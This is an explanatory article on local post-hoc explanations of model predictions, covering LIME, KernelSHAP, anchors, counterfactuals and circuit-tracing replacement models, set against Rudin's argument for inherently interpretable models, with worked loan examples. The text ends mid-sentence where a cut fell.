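# Local post-hoc explanations of individual predictions: fidelity, failure and the interpretable alternative

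## What it means to explain one prediction

A local post-hoc explanation describes why a trained machine-learning model gave one particular output, such as a low credit score for one applicant. It is "post-hoc" because a separate procedure produces it after training, and "local" because it covers one case rather than the whole model. The best-known procedures are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs near the case, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Both work on models that nobody can follow by hand. A random forest, for example, often combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and a single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications.

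People want explanations of individual predictions for different reasons. A developer may be looking for a fault, a doctor may be deciding whether to act on a predicted diagnosis, and a rejected loan applicant may want to know what to do next. European law now gives some applicants a right to an explanation. Following one loan application through a bank shows how such questions differ.

### From the form to the decision

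*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in a current account, whom an automated system rejects. Suppose the form also asks about her housing and how many months she has been in her present job, and she leaves the job question blank.

Many models need a complete row of numbers, so somebody has to turn the form into one first. *Preprocessing data* and *Imputation of missing values*, two chapters in the manual of the popular Python library scikit-learn, define four standard steps. Standardising subtracts a column's average from each value and divides the result by the column's standard deviation, which puts incomes in the tens of thousands and ages in the tens on comparable scales. Binning replaces a number with the interval it falls into.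 One-hot encoding turns a category into one column per possible answer, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Imputation fills a blank with an estimate, such as the column's median, and an extra column can mark which values are estimates.

If past applicants had an average income of $60,000 (standard deviation $20,000) and an average balance of $12,000 (standard deviation $8,000), her form might come out like this:

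| On the form | Preparation | In the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Income $50,000 | Standardising | −0.5 |
| Balance $4,000 | Standardising | −1.0 |
| Age 32 | Binning, then one-hot encoding | 1 under "26 to 35", 0 under the other age bands |
| Housing: rents | One-hot encoding | rents 1, owns 0, other 0 |
| Months in present job: blank | Imputation with the median | 40, and 1 under "was blank" |

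A feature is one input variable of a model. Her single answer about housing has become three features, and the box she left empty now holds an ordinary-looking value of 40 months. An explanation in terms of the prepared row can therefore contain things she never wrote.

The target model is the trained model whose prediction needs explaining. In mathematical terms it is a function *f* that takes a row *x* of *d* features and returns a number *f*(*x*), the score. The decision comes from a further step: the bank picks a threshold *t* and lends when *f*(*x*) is at least *t*. Imagine a very simple bank whose model ignores age, housing and employment. With income and balance in thousands of dollars, its formula is

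score = 0.11 + 0.005 × income + 0.01 × balance,

and its threshold is 0.5. (Writing the formula for standardised inputs would change the coefficients and leave every score the same.) The applicant scores 0.11 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.40, and the bank refuses. Had the bank set its threshold at 0.35 she would have the loan, with the same model and the same score. So part of the reason for the refusal lies outside the model altogether, and an explanation of the score alone leaves it out.

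### What "why" could be asking

She might want to know which features lowered her score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that address this, phrases the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" An attribution is a number that a method assigns to a feature for its part in one prediction. In the simple bank, the average applicant scores 0.11 + 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.53. Our applicant earns 10 thousand less than average, which accounts for −0.05, and has 8 thousand less in the account, which accounts for −0.08. Every other feature gets zero, so the attributions add up to −0.13, the difference between her score of 0.40 and the average applicant's 0.53.

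By this calculation her savings are the main problem, but that result depends on the comparison group. If we compare her instead with a group who average $80,000 in income and the same $4,000 in savings as she has, the attributions become −0.15 for income and zero for savings, though neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every attribution method involves such choices, so a ranking of features means little until its author states which comparison the method made.

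Or she might be asking how the bank's model behaves on people like her. If the model is a two-term formula, anyone can work that out. If it is a random forest, an analyst can build a surrogate, which is a simple model fitted to imitate the target model around one input. The analyst alters the applicant's details many times, runs each altered row through the target model, and fits a short formula to the resulting scores. The fitting doesn't use data on whether real borrowers repaid. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced this method as LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Under their approach, the formula only needs to match the model's behaviour near the case, because matching it everywhere is often impossible without reproducing the whole model.

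The analyst chooses the neighbourhood, which is the distribution of altered inputs used to fit the surrogate, and this choice can change the explanation. Suppose the simple bank stops raising the score for savings above $15,000. An analyst who varies the applicant's balance evenly between zero and $10,000 and fits a straight line finds that each extra thousand adds 0.01 to the score. Another analyst, who varies it evenly between zero and $50,000, gets a line that rises by only about 0.002 per thousand, because most of the altered applicants have more than $15,000 and extra savings no longer affect their scores. Each line is the best straight-line fit for its neighbourhood, but only the steeper one describes what would happen to this applicant if she saved a little more.

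A refused borrower probably cares most about what would get the loan approved. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model would have decided differently. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed giving these explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In its example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. In the simple bank, a balance of $14,000 raises the applicant to 0.50, and so does an income of $70,000. Both answers are correct, and the 2017 paper recommends often giving people several varied counterfactuals, since the smallest change may not be the most helpful.

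A counterfactual gives the model's output at a single point, but the person who receives it will usually infer more. Günther and colleagues imagine their applicant planning to save $5,000 a year for two years. She will be 34 by then, and she assumes that being two years older makes no difference and that saving more than the suggested amount could not hurt. Both assumptions hold under the simple bank's formula, but they may fail under a more complex model. In a random forest whose decisions the same paper plots, working more hours than the counterfactual suggests turns the approval back into a refusal. How far an applicant can rely on a counterfactual when deciding what to change therefore depends on how the model treats nearby applicants, which the counterfactual does not show.

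*FADO* (2026), a paper on learning causal explanations from data, separates the question "why did the model make this prediction?" from the similar causal question of which variables would change the real outcome if someone intervened on them. For example, an applicant who borrows $10,000 from a relative for a week raises her balance and therefore her score, but she doesn't become more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attributions with causes is a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings.

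### Local or global, post-hoc or inherent

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) describes a global interpretation as one that reveals the overall structure of a fitted model, and a local interpretation as one that holds for a single observation or a limited part of the input space. The two can differ without either being wrong. At the bank that stops counting savings at $15,000, savings matter across applicants as a whole, but a few thousand dollars more or less makes no difference for an applicant with $30,000. Ribeiro and colleagues make the general point that a feature can be important globally but unimportant near a given case, or the reverse.

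The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explainer because a person can read its calculation directly. The simple bank's formula and a short decision tree are both examples. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such models as constrained in form to be useful to someone or to respect what is known about the domain, for instance by using few features or never letting the score fall as income rises. She adds that no single definition fits every domain. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish the two approaches by when they apply. An interpretable model is constrained while it is being built, which can reduce its predictive accuracy, whereas a post-hoc method explains a finished model without changing its predictions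 but may describe them badly.

The border is blurry in practice, as *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, acknowledges. For a linear model, multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value and subtracting the average effect gives that feature's Shapley value, which SHAP estimates for arbitrary models. The −0.05 and −0.08 above are Shapley values, so reading the bank's formula and running a post-hoc method on it give the same numbers. Readability is also a matter of degree. A regression with hundreds of features is hard to take in as a whole, though each coefficient still has a meaning. A decision tree too large for anyone to hold in mind still yields one short path of yes-or-no tests for a single applicant.

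### Faithful, true, stable, understandable

An explanation has fidelity if it agrees with the target model, and accuracy if it agrees with the real world. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two possible errors, one between the data and the model and another between the model and the explanation. As Allen and colleagues point out, a post-hoc explanation supports a discovery about the world only if the model matches the data and the explanation matches the model. Someone who only wants to know what the model does needs just the explanation to match the model, and for that reason *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, another chapter of Molnar's book, accepts low accuracy in an explanation of a poor model.

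Ribeiro and colleagues give a good example of a faithful explanation of a mistaken model. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of the held-out test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation is absurd as a statement about atheists, but it exposed the classifier's reliance on header words, a fault that was not apparent from its test accuracy.

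According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the widely used German credit file has severe errors in its coding information, the key to what each recorded value means. A perfectly faithful explanation of a model trained on that file could identify the right column but give it the wrong meaning. The corrected version contains 1,000 real loans from 1973 to 1975, of which 300 went bad, and bad loans are heavily over-represented in the sample. A model trained on it without adjustment will overstate how often people default, and no explanation of the model will reveal this by itself.

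A surrogate can also match a model's outputs without matching its calculation. Rudin's example is models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history explicitly and do not use race, but both features correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with. A surrogate that uses race could therefore reproduce most of a model's predictions even though the model never received race as an input. A judge who read "the model predicts arrest because this person is black" would form a false belief about the model, however often the surrogate agreed with it.

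Stability is how little an explanation changes when the procedure is repeated or slightly altered. LIME draws its altered inputs at random, so two runs on one applicant can produce different weights. According to Molnar's chapter, a method is also unstable if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical applicants, unless the model's predictions for them also differ sharply. Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader understands the explanation. Molnar describes it as difficult to measure and extremely important to get right. One rough test is whether people can predict the model's behaviour after reading the explanation.

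An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. If a program gives every applicant the explanation "your income", its output is stable and easy to understand but doesn't reliably show how the model reached its prediction. A printout of every tree in a random forest has perfect fidelity but is too long to be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues note that even a linear model stops being interpretable once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, although each weight can be inspected.

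Researchers disagree about whether local post-hoc explanations can be faithful and readable enough to rely on. Ribeiro and colleagues hold that a simple approximation that is faithful near the case helps people decide whether to trust a prediction or a model they could not otherwise examine. Rudin holds that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and build models they can read directly. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all of its inputs only if it is already simple. They prove one version of this for tabular data, records in rows and columns like the bank's.

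## The case for approximating the model around one prediction

People who favour local post-hoc explanations usually begin with accuracy. On large datasets the most accurate model is often one that nobody can interpret, and they would rather explain its predictions one at a time than replace it with a simpler, less accurate one. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas a complex model needs a simpler model to approximate it.

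The analyst can build that stand-in from the target model's outputs alone. Ribeiro and colleagues, who designed LIME, count this as an advantage because one explainer then works for every model, including kinds not yet invented. They also note that a bank choosing between models can compare explanations of all of them. Molnar adds in the textbook chapter *LIME* that if the bank later switches to a better model, its staff can go on reading the same kind of explanation. The explanation can also use features other than the model's own. Many text classifiers turn each word into a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but an explanation can still be given in terms of which words were present.

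Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that test accuracy is not enough to justify trust. They cite a dataset in which a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome the model had to predict. A model that uses the number scores very well on test records from the same source, and a developer who looks only at the records and predictions will struggle to see why. The fault is obvious if "patient ID" appears in the explanation of a single prediction.

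### LIME, step by step

Molnar's example is a spam filter for YouTube comments, a decision tree too deep to read. It gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. LIME makes copies of the comment with random words deleted and runs each copy through the filter. In the copies Molnar prints, those that keep "channel!" still score 99%, and those without it score 17%. LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original, measured here as the share of words kept, so a copy missing one of the seven words gets 0.86 and a copy missing two gets 0.71. It then fits a linear formula to the filter's scores, with the closest copies counting most. In this formula, "channel!" has a large positive weight and "visit" has a weight of zero.

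In general terms, LIME looks for the explanation *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the target model, *g* comes from a family of formulas that the analyst is willing to read, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the case *x*:

*L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the altered inputs *z*. Each has a simplified version *z*′, a row of ones and zeros marking which parts of the original remain. *D* is a distance, and the width σ sets how quickly an altered input's influence falls with distance from the case. For the penalty, Ribeiro and colleagues use a hard limit of *K* features. Finding the best *K* features exactly takes too long, so LIME first selects them with the lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their weights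 by least squares. With 5,000 altered inputs, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

Loan records have to be altered differently, because a feature such as age can't be deleted. For numerical features, the standard software draws new values from a normal distribution with that feature's average and standard deviation in the training data. The altered applicants therefore cluster around the average applicant rather than the one whose prediction is being explained, and only the distance weights make the fit local. Molnar calls this problematic, though he grants that it makes LIME more likely to sample some applicants whose predictions differ from that applicant's. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, describe the choices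 of neighbourhood and sampling as arbitrary and urge great care with explanations that depend heavily on them. Changing only the width of the neighbourhood can turn a feature's estimated effect from positive to negative.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede two limits. An explanation in terms of image patches cannot show why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is not in any one patch. And if the model curves sharply even close to the case, no short linear formula will be faithful. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered inputs and showing the user the result with the explanation.

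### What the LIME experiments found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME picks the right features by running it on models they could already read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, and restricted them so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of the words the models used, which is good evidence that LIME works on simple models. They couldn't run the same check on their 1,000-tree forest, because nobody knew which features LIME should find there.

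Their experiments with people tested usefulness more directly. One used the newsgroup classifier that relied on header words, which scored 94% on held-out newsgroup messages but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about atheism and Christianity. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone relying on the usual test score would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers who were shown explanations of both classifiers' predictions were good at choosing which would do better in the real world. They also chose well using explanations from a cruder method that deletes influential words one after another, although LIME did better. In a further experiment, workers with no training in machine learning marked words that looked irrelevant, and the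 researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier, repeating this for three rounds with new workers in each. A worker took 3.6 minutes on average, so producing a classifier that did much better on the web pages took just under eleven minutes of work in total.

In the best-known experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the same students answered twice, some of the change may come from taking a second look. Still, an increase of 13 students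 out of 27 is a large effect. The case for LIME is strongest for this kind of use, where a developer is looking for a fault that is easy to recognise once it is visible. None of these experiments tested whether a person affected by a decision could use the explanation to predict what the model would do next.

### KernelSHAP and contributions that add up

Unlike LIME's weights, SHAP's must add up to the prediction. The rule behind SHAP comes from the game theory problem of dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payout.

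A coalition *S* is a set of features whose real values the method keeps. The other features count as absent, but most models refuse a row with gaps, so something has to fill them. KernelSHAP takes the values from background data, a set of other records. It pastes the applicant's values for the features in *S* into every background record, runs the results through the target model, and averages the scores. That average is *v*(*S*), the value of the coalition. With *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

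φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum covers every coalition that leaves *i* out and |*S*| is the number of features in it. The factorials look forbidding but only encode an average over orders. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the value changes when *i* arrives. The average of those changes is φᵢ. Within any one order the changes run from the background average *v*(∅) to the actual prediction *f*(*x*), so the Shapley values always sum to *f*(*x*) − *v*(∅).

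Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions must account for the whole prediction, an absent feature must get zero, and if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set of other features as before, its attribution must not fall. LIME's attributions can break the first or the third rule because its designers chose the distance weights by judgement.

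The same paper shows how to get Shapley values out of a regression much like LIME's. KernelSHAP represents each coalition as a row of ones and zeros, gives it the weight

(*d* − 1) / [ C(*d*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*d* − |*S*|) ],

where C(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of coalitions of that size, and fits a linear formula to the values *v*(*S*). The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one. In practice, as Sarpong and Commey explain, the software treats these two as hard constraints: the formula must equal the background average when every feature is absent and the prediction when every feature is present. Ten features make 1,024 coalitions and thirty make over a billion, so the method usually has to work from a sample.

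The uniqueness proof is impressive, but it takes the values *v*(*S*) as given and so leaves open what it means for a feature to be "absent". Lundberg and Lee define absence by the model's average prediction among people who share the applicant's known values, then assume that the features are independent to make the calculation practical. Under that assumption, KernelSHAP may combine our applicant's age of 32 with another person's 30 years in the same job and run the model on the result.

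### A loan with two ways to qualify

These numbers can mislead even when the arithmetic is exact. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has sufficient income and either a guarantor or collateral, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). One applicant has all three, and we compare her with someone who has none.

The three features can be added in six orders. In four of them, income comes after the guarantor, the collateral or both, and adding it turns the refusal into an approval. In the other two, income comes first and the second feature added turns the refusal into an approval. That feature is the guarantor in one order and the collateral in the other. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the guarantor and the collateral.

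An analyst could instead list all eight combinations and fit a linear formula to them, weighting each combination equally. The model approves three of the four combinations with income and none of the four without it, so the coefficient for income is 0.75. It approves two of the four with a guarantor and one of the four without, so the coefficient for a guarantor is 0.25, and the coefficient for collateral is the same. Or she could use occlusion, which removes one feature at a time from the applicant's actual record and notes how the prediction changes.

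| Calculation | Income | Guarantor | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Equal-weight linear fit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the guarantor withdraws, the applicant keeps her loan, because she still has collateral. The guarantor's Shapley value of 1/6 is its share of the difference between her approval and the other person's refusal, averaged over every order of adding the features. It does not mean that losing the guarantor would hurt her application a little. The linear coefficient is how much higher the approval rate would be among people with a guarantor than among people without one if all eight combinations of features were equally common. Of the three methods, only occlusion measures the effect of losing the guarantor and nothing else. But it gives the guarantor and the collateral zero each, even though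 she would be refused if she lost both.

The first two rows differ because KernelSHAP must match the model exactly when a person has none of the three features and when they have all three. For the six coalitions in between, its formula gives equal weight to each, as the ordinary fit does. The ordinary fit has an intercept of −0.25, so it predicts −0.25 for a person with none of the features, when the model's output is 0. Requiring exact matches in both cases moves the coefficients from 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

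Changing the background data changes the numbers again. If it contains two people, one with nothing and one with sufficient income but no guarantor or collateral, each of the three features gets exactly 1/3. A reader could not infer the "or" in the bank's rule from any of these sets of numbers. A model that added 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each of the others would have the same Shapley values as the original bank's rule, even though losing the guarantor would lower her score under that model and not under the bank's rule.

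Lundberg and Lee's evidence that people find Shapley values natural comes from puzzles of about this size. They told crowd workers about a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 when she has both, and 0 when she has neither, and asked them to divide a score of 2 between the symptoms. In another story, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly and together earned $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. The Shapley values are 1 and 1 for the symptoms, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. People's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with the rival methods, so the rule matches how many people divide credit when they understand the game. But the sickness puzzle has the same problem as the loan example, because the cough gets a credit of +1 even though the score would rise from 2 to 5 if the patient stopped coughing.

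### Rules instead of weights

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, responded to a weakness in their own earlier method. A linear explanation doesn't say how far it applies. LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight in a review that calls a film "not bad", and a reader may carry that over to a sentence where "not" counts against the film. An anchor is an if-then rule that is enough, almost by itself, to fix the prediction. The rule *A* must hold for the case, and among altered inputs where *A* also holds, the model must give the same prediction at least 95% of the time:

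P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *A* holds for *z* ) ≥ 0.95.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, querying the model until a rule passes with high confidence. It favors passing rules with larger coverage, the share of altered inputs they apply to. For a model of 400 boosted trees trained on loans from the Lending Club website, one anchor is "FICO score of 649 or less: bad loan" (FICO is an American credit score). Borderline cases may need longer rules.

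In our three-feature example, "income suffices and there is a guarantor" is an anchor, and so is the same rule with collateral in place of the guarantor. Income alone is not an anchor, because the model approves only 75% of the combinations that include it. For this applicant the rule is more useful than any row of the table, since it shows that she doesn't need the collateral. It doesn't cover people without a guarantor. In the anchors paper's user study, participants predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort from anchors than from linear explanations.

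### Eight methods with one recipe

With so many methods available, an analyst can easily get two different explanations of one prediction and have no principled way to choose. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, traced the disagreement to its source by showing that eight popular methods do the same thing, which they call local function approximation. Each method looks for

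*g*\* = the *g* in *G* that minimises the average of ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from *Z*.

Here *x*₀ is the case, ξ is random noise that alters it, and *Z* is the distribution of that noise, which defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures disagreement between the target model and the explanation, and its average may be zero only if the two agree on every altered input. For all eight methods, *G* is the family of linear formulas. The methods differ in how they alter the case and in whether the formula has to match the model's outputs or its gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each feature.

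| Method | How it alters the case | What the formula must match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Switches sets of features off, favouring small changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switches sets of features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Singles out one feature at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise to every feature | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise to every feature | Gradients |
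| Vanilla Gradients | Adds noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |

Most of these methods come from different traditions, and only LIME and C-LIME were explicitly designed to approximate a function. To check the mathematics, Han and colleagues used seven of the methods to explain 100 predictions, once with standard software and once with their own procedure. The two versions of each explanation were very similar.

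From this they derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Each formula in *G* has a worst-case error, its largest error on any input, and *d* is the smallest worst-case error in *G*. If the target model isn't itself in *G*, then *d* is greater than zero. The theorem is that however well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its error reaches at least *d*. This follows because the explanation is itself a formula in *G*, so its error must be at least *d* at some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input will do.

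In the previous section's example, the bank stops raising the score once savings pass $15,000. Between zero and $50,000, every straight line misses the score by at least 0.05 at some balance. A line fitted to balances below $10,000 matches the score exactly there but overstates it by 0.35 at $50,000. The theorem doesn't identify the neighbourhood where an explanation fails or show that the user has any reason to care about it. An error at $50,000 doesn't affect an applicant with $4,000 who wonders about saving another $2,000. The theorem does rule out an explanation that is best for all purposes, but a defender of local explanations can accept that and state which neighbourhood the explanation covers.

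Han and colleagues propose choosing a method with a sanity check they call model recovery. If the target model is already a formula of the kind the method produces, the method should return that formula. For a linear model with numerical inputs, the three methods that add noise pass. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and the two scaling methods instead return each coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value for that input. The simple bank's coefficients are 0.005 per thousand dollars of income and 0.01 per thousand of savings. For the applicant with $50,000 in income and $4,000 in savings, the multiplied values are 0.25 and 0.04. Savings look twice as important as income when judged by the coefficients, but income looks about six times as important as savings when judged by the multiplied values.

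Whether this counts as a failure depends on what she wanted to know. If she wants to know how another thousand dollars would change her score, she needs the coefficients, whereas 0.25 is the part of her score that she would lose if her income were zero. Another of their examples is a clearer failure. If a model's output rises and falls like a wave as a feature grows, the output at the applicant's value may equal the output at zero. A method that only switches the feature on and off will then find no effect, even if a small change in the feature would change the prediction a lot. They recommend the noise-adding methods for numerical features and the switching methods for yes-or-no features. They recommend none of the eight methods for features with several separate values, such as number of children.

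The researchers also tested the methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data. The task was to identify features that hardly matter, so a method did well if the features it ranked lowest could be changed without affecting the prediction. The switching and scaling methods did best when the researchers set those features to zero, but SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when they added random noise instead. Which method does best therefore depends partly on how the test changes the features.

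### Replacement models for a single prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea inside language models. The Anthropic team trained a readable substitute for a model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that do much of its computation between attention steps. Only a few of the substitute's units are active at a time, and people can label many of them. In an 18-layer model, the largest version chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on only 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns at their values for that prompt and add error terms, each equal to the difference between the original block's output and the substitute's. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that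 the match holds only there, because the error terms are specific to the input. The team can then graph which units influenced which in producing the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a matching output doesn't guarantee a matching mechanism. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but drifted apart over further layers. Freezing attention also hides why the model attended to one word and not another. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model answered "B", and the graph traced this to the correct option without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph also doesn't explain the error terms, which made up almost everything on one garbled request for malware, or show units that mattered because they were suppressed. A review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath with researchers from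 several laboratories calls such graphs "execution traces", because they can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds in general. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's team has since turned from its earlier main aim of fully decomposing models into readable parts towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

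## The case for using a model that can be read directly

Rudin's first argument for using readable models in high-stakes decisions is that an explanation that only approximates a model must be wrong about it on some inputs. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, a bank could use the explanation and discard the model. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time. It is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether they are among those it is wrong for. Rudin concludes that they can't trust the explanation or the model it is supposed to explain.

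This argument is strongest against a surrogate meant to cover all applicants, because a local explanation has a narrower scope. At the bank that stops counting savings at $15,000, "each extra thousand adds 0.01" is exactly right for anyone who stays below that level, and a counterfactual is true at the one point it describes. But Rudin is right about the position of the applicant, who seldom learns how far such a statement applies and would need the model to find out.

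Rudin argues that when the features are meaningful, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones, so accuracy is often not a reason to prefer a black box. She came to this view while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy records, some of them more than a century old. On a fixed dataset the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements.

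Complexity also causes mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts used widely when Rudin wrote, requires more than 130 entries about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. The score also doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

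Rudin accepts that readable models take more work. Finding a short, accurate formula can be a hard computational problem, and a subject expert has to decide what counts as readable in their field. But she argues that for a high-stakes decision, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proposes readable models as the default for many such decisions, except where a model is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason, or where there is no practical way to build a readable one.

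### Why an accurate simple model is likely to exist

Rudin's theoretical reason for optimism is that many datasets allow a large number of different models that are about equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

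{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }.

*F* is the class of models under consideration, *L* is the error on the training data, *f*\* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the analyst will tolerate.

Suppose every complex model has a simple one within distance δ of it, where distance measures how differently two models behave. Suppose also that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, meaning a model and everything within δ of it. Then the simple model near the centre of the ball is in the Rashomon set, so it is both simple and accurate. If the set contains several such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least one simple model in each.

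A cruder version of the argument uses only counting. If 1% of 100,000 models are accurate, a random selection of 526 has a more than 99% chance of including an accurate one. Semenova and colleagues admit that this is artificial, because nobody picks simple models at random. It matters more whether simple models come close to the accurate ones, and they may not when the outcome depends on an intricate combination of features. Their guarantee about future cases also requires a condition that nobody can check, because it involves the error on all future data.

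If very different algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. On a loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin and colleagues found that seven kinds of model were right between 70% and 74% of the time, and the most accurate was readable. The organisers of the competition that used this dataset had asked for a black box with an explanation.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument mainly to noisy problems, such as loan default and re-arrest, in which two people with identical records can have different outcomes. A very flexible model fits the noise in its training data, so the analyst has to move to a simpler class of models anyway, and a larger share of the models in that class perform about equally well. Image recognition is different because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and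 Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate that field.

Noise in real outcomes also makes a model easier to replace than to explain. A trained forest's outputs contain no such noise, because it always gives the same applicant the same score. Rudin and colleagues point out that imitating the forest with a simple formula will probably require a trade-off between simplicity and fit, whereas fitting a simple formula to real outcomes often will not. For example, a forest and a short scorecard might each be right about 72 borrowers in 100 but disagree about 16, with each right about eight of those. The scorecard would be a poor explanation of the forest because of those disagreements, but it could replace the forest without losing accuracy.

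Because many models can be about equally accurate (the Rashomon set), an explanation of any one of them is less informative about the world. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature of the FICO data at a time and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the error of boosted trees by 18% but that of logistic regression by only 2%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. This also applies to readable models. A bank could have chosen another, equally accurate one that would have approved some of the people it refused. Rudin and colleagues treat this as freedom to choose a model that is fairer or fits expert knowledge better. Software can now list the candidates, such as the 1,365 best short decision trees for one set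 of re-arrest data.

### Reading a decision off the model

Rudin gives an example of a rule list, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
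4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a man of 22 with two prior offences, rule 2 is the whole explanation. It is exact, because applying rule 2 is how the model reached its prediction. He can also see that the model would predict no arrest if he were 24 with the same record. CORELS picks the list that minimises

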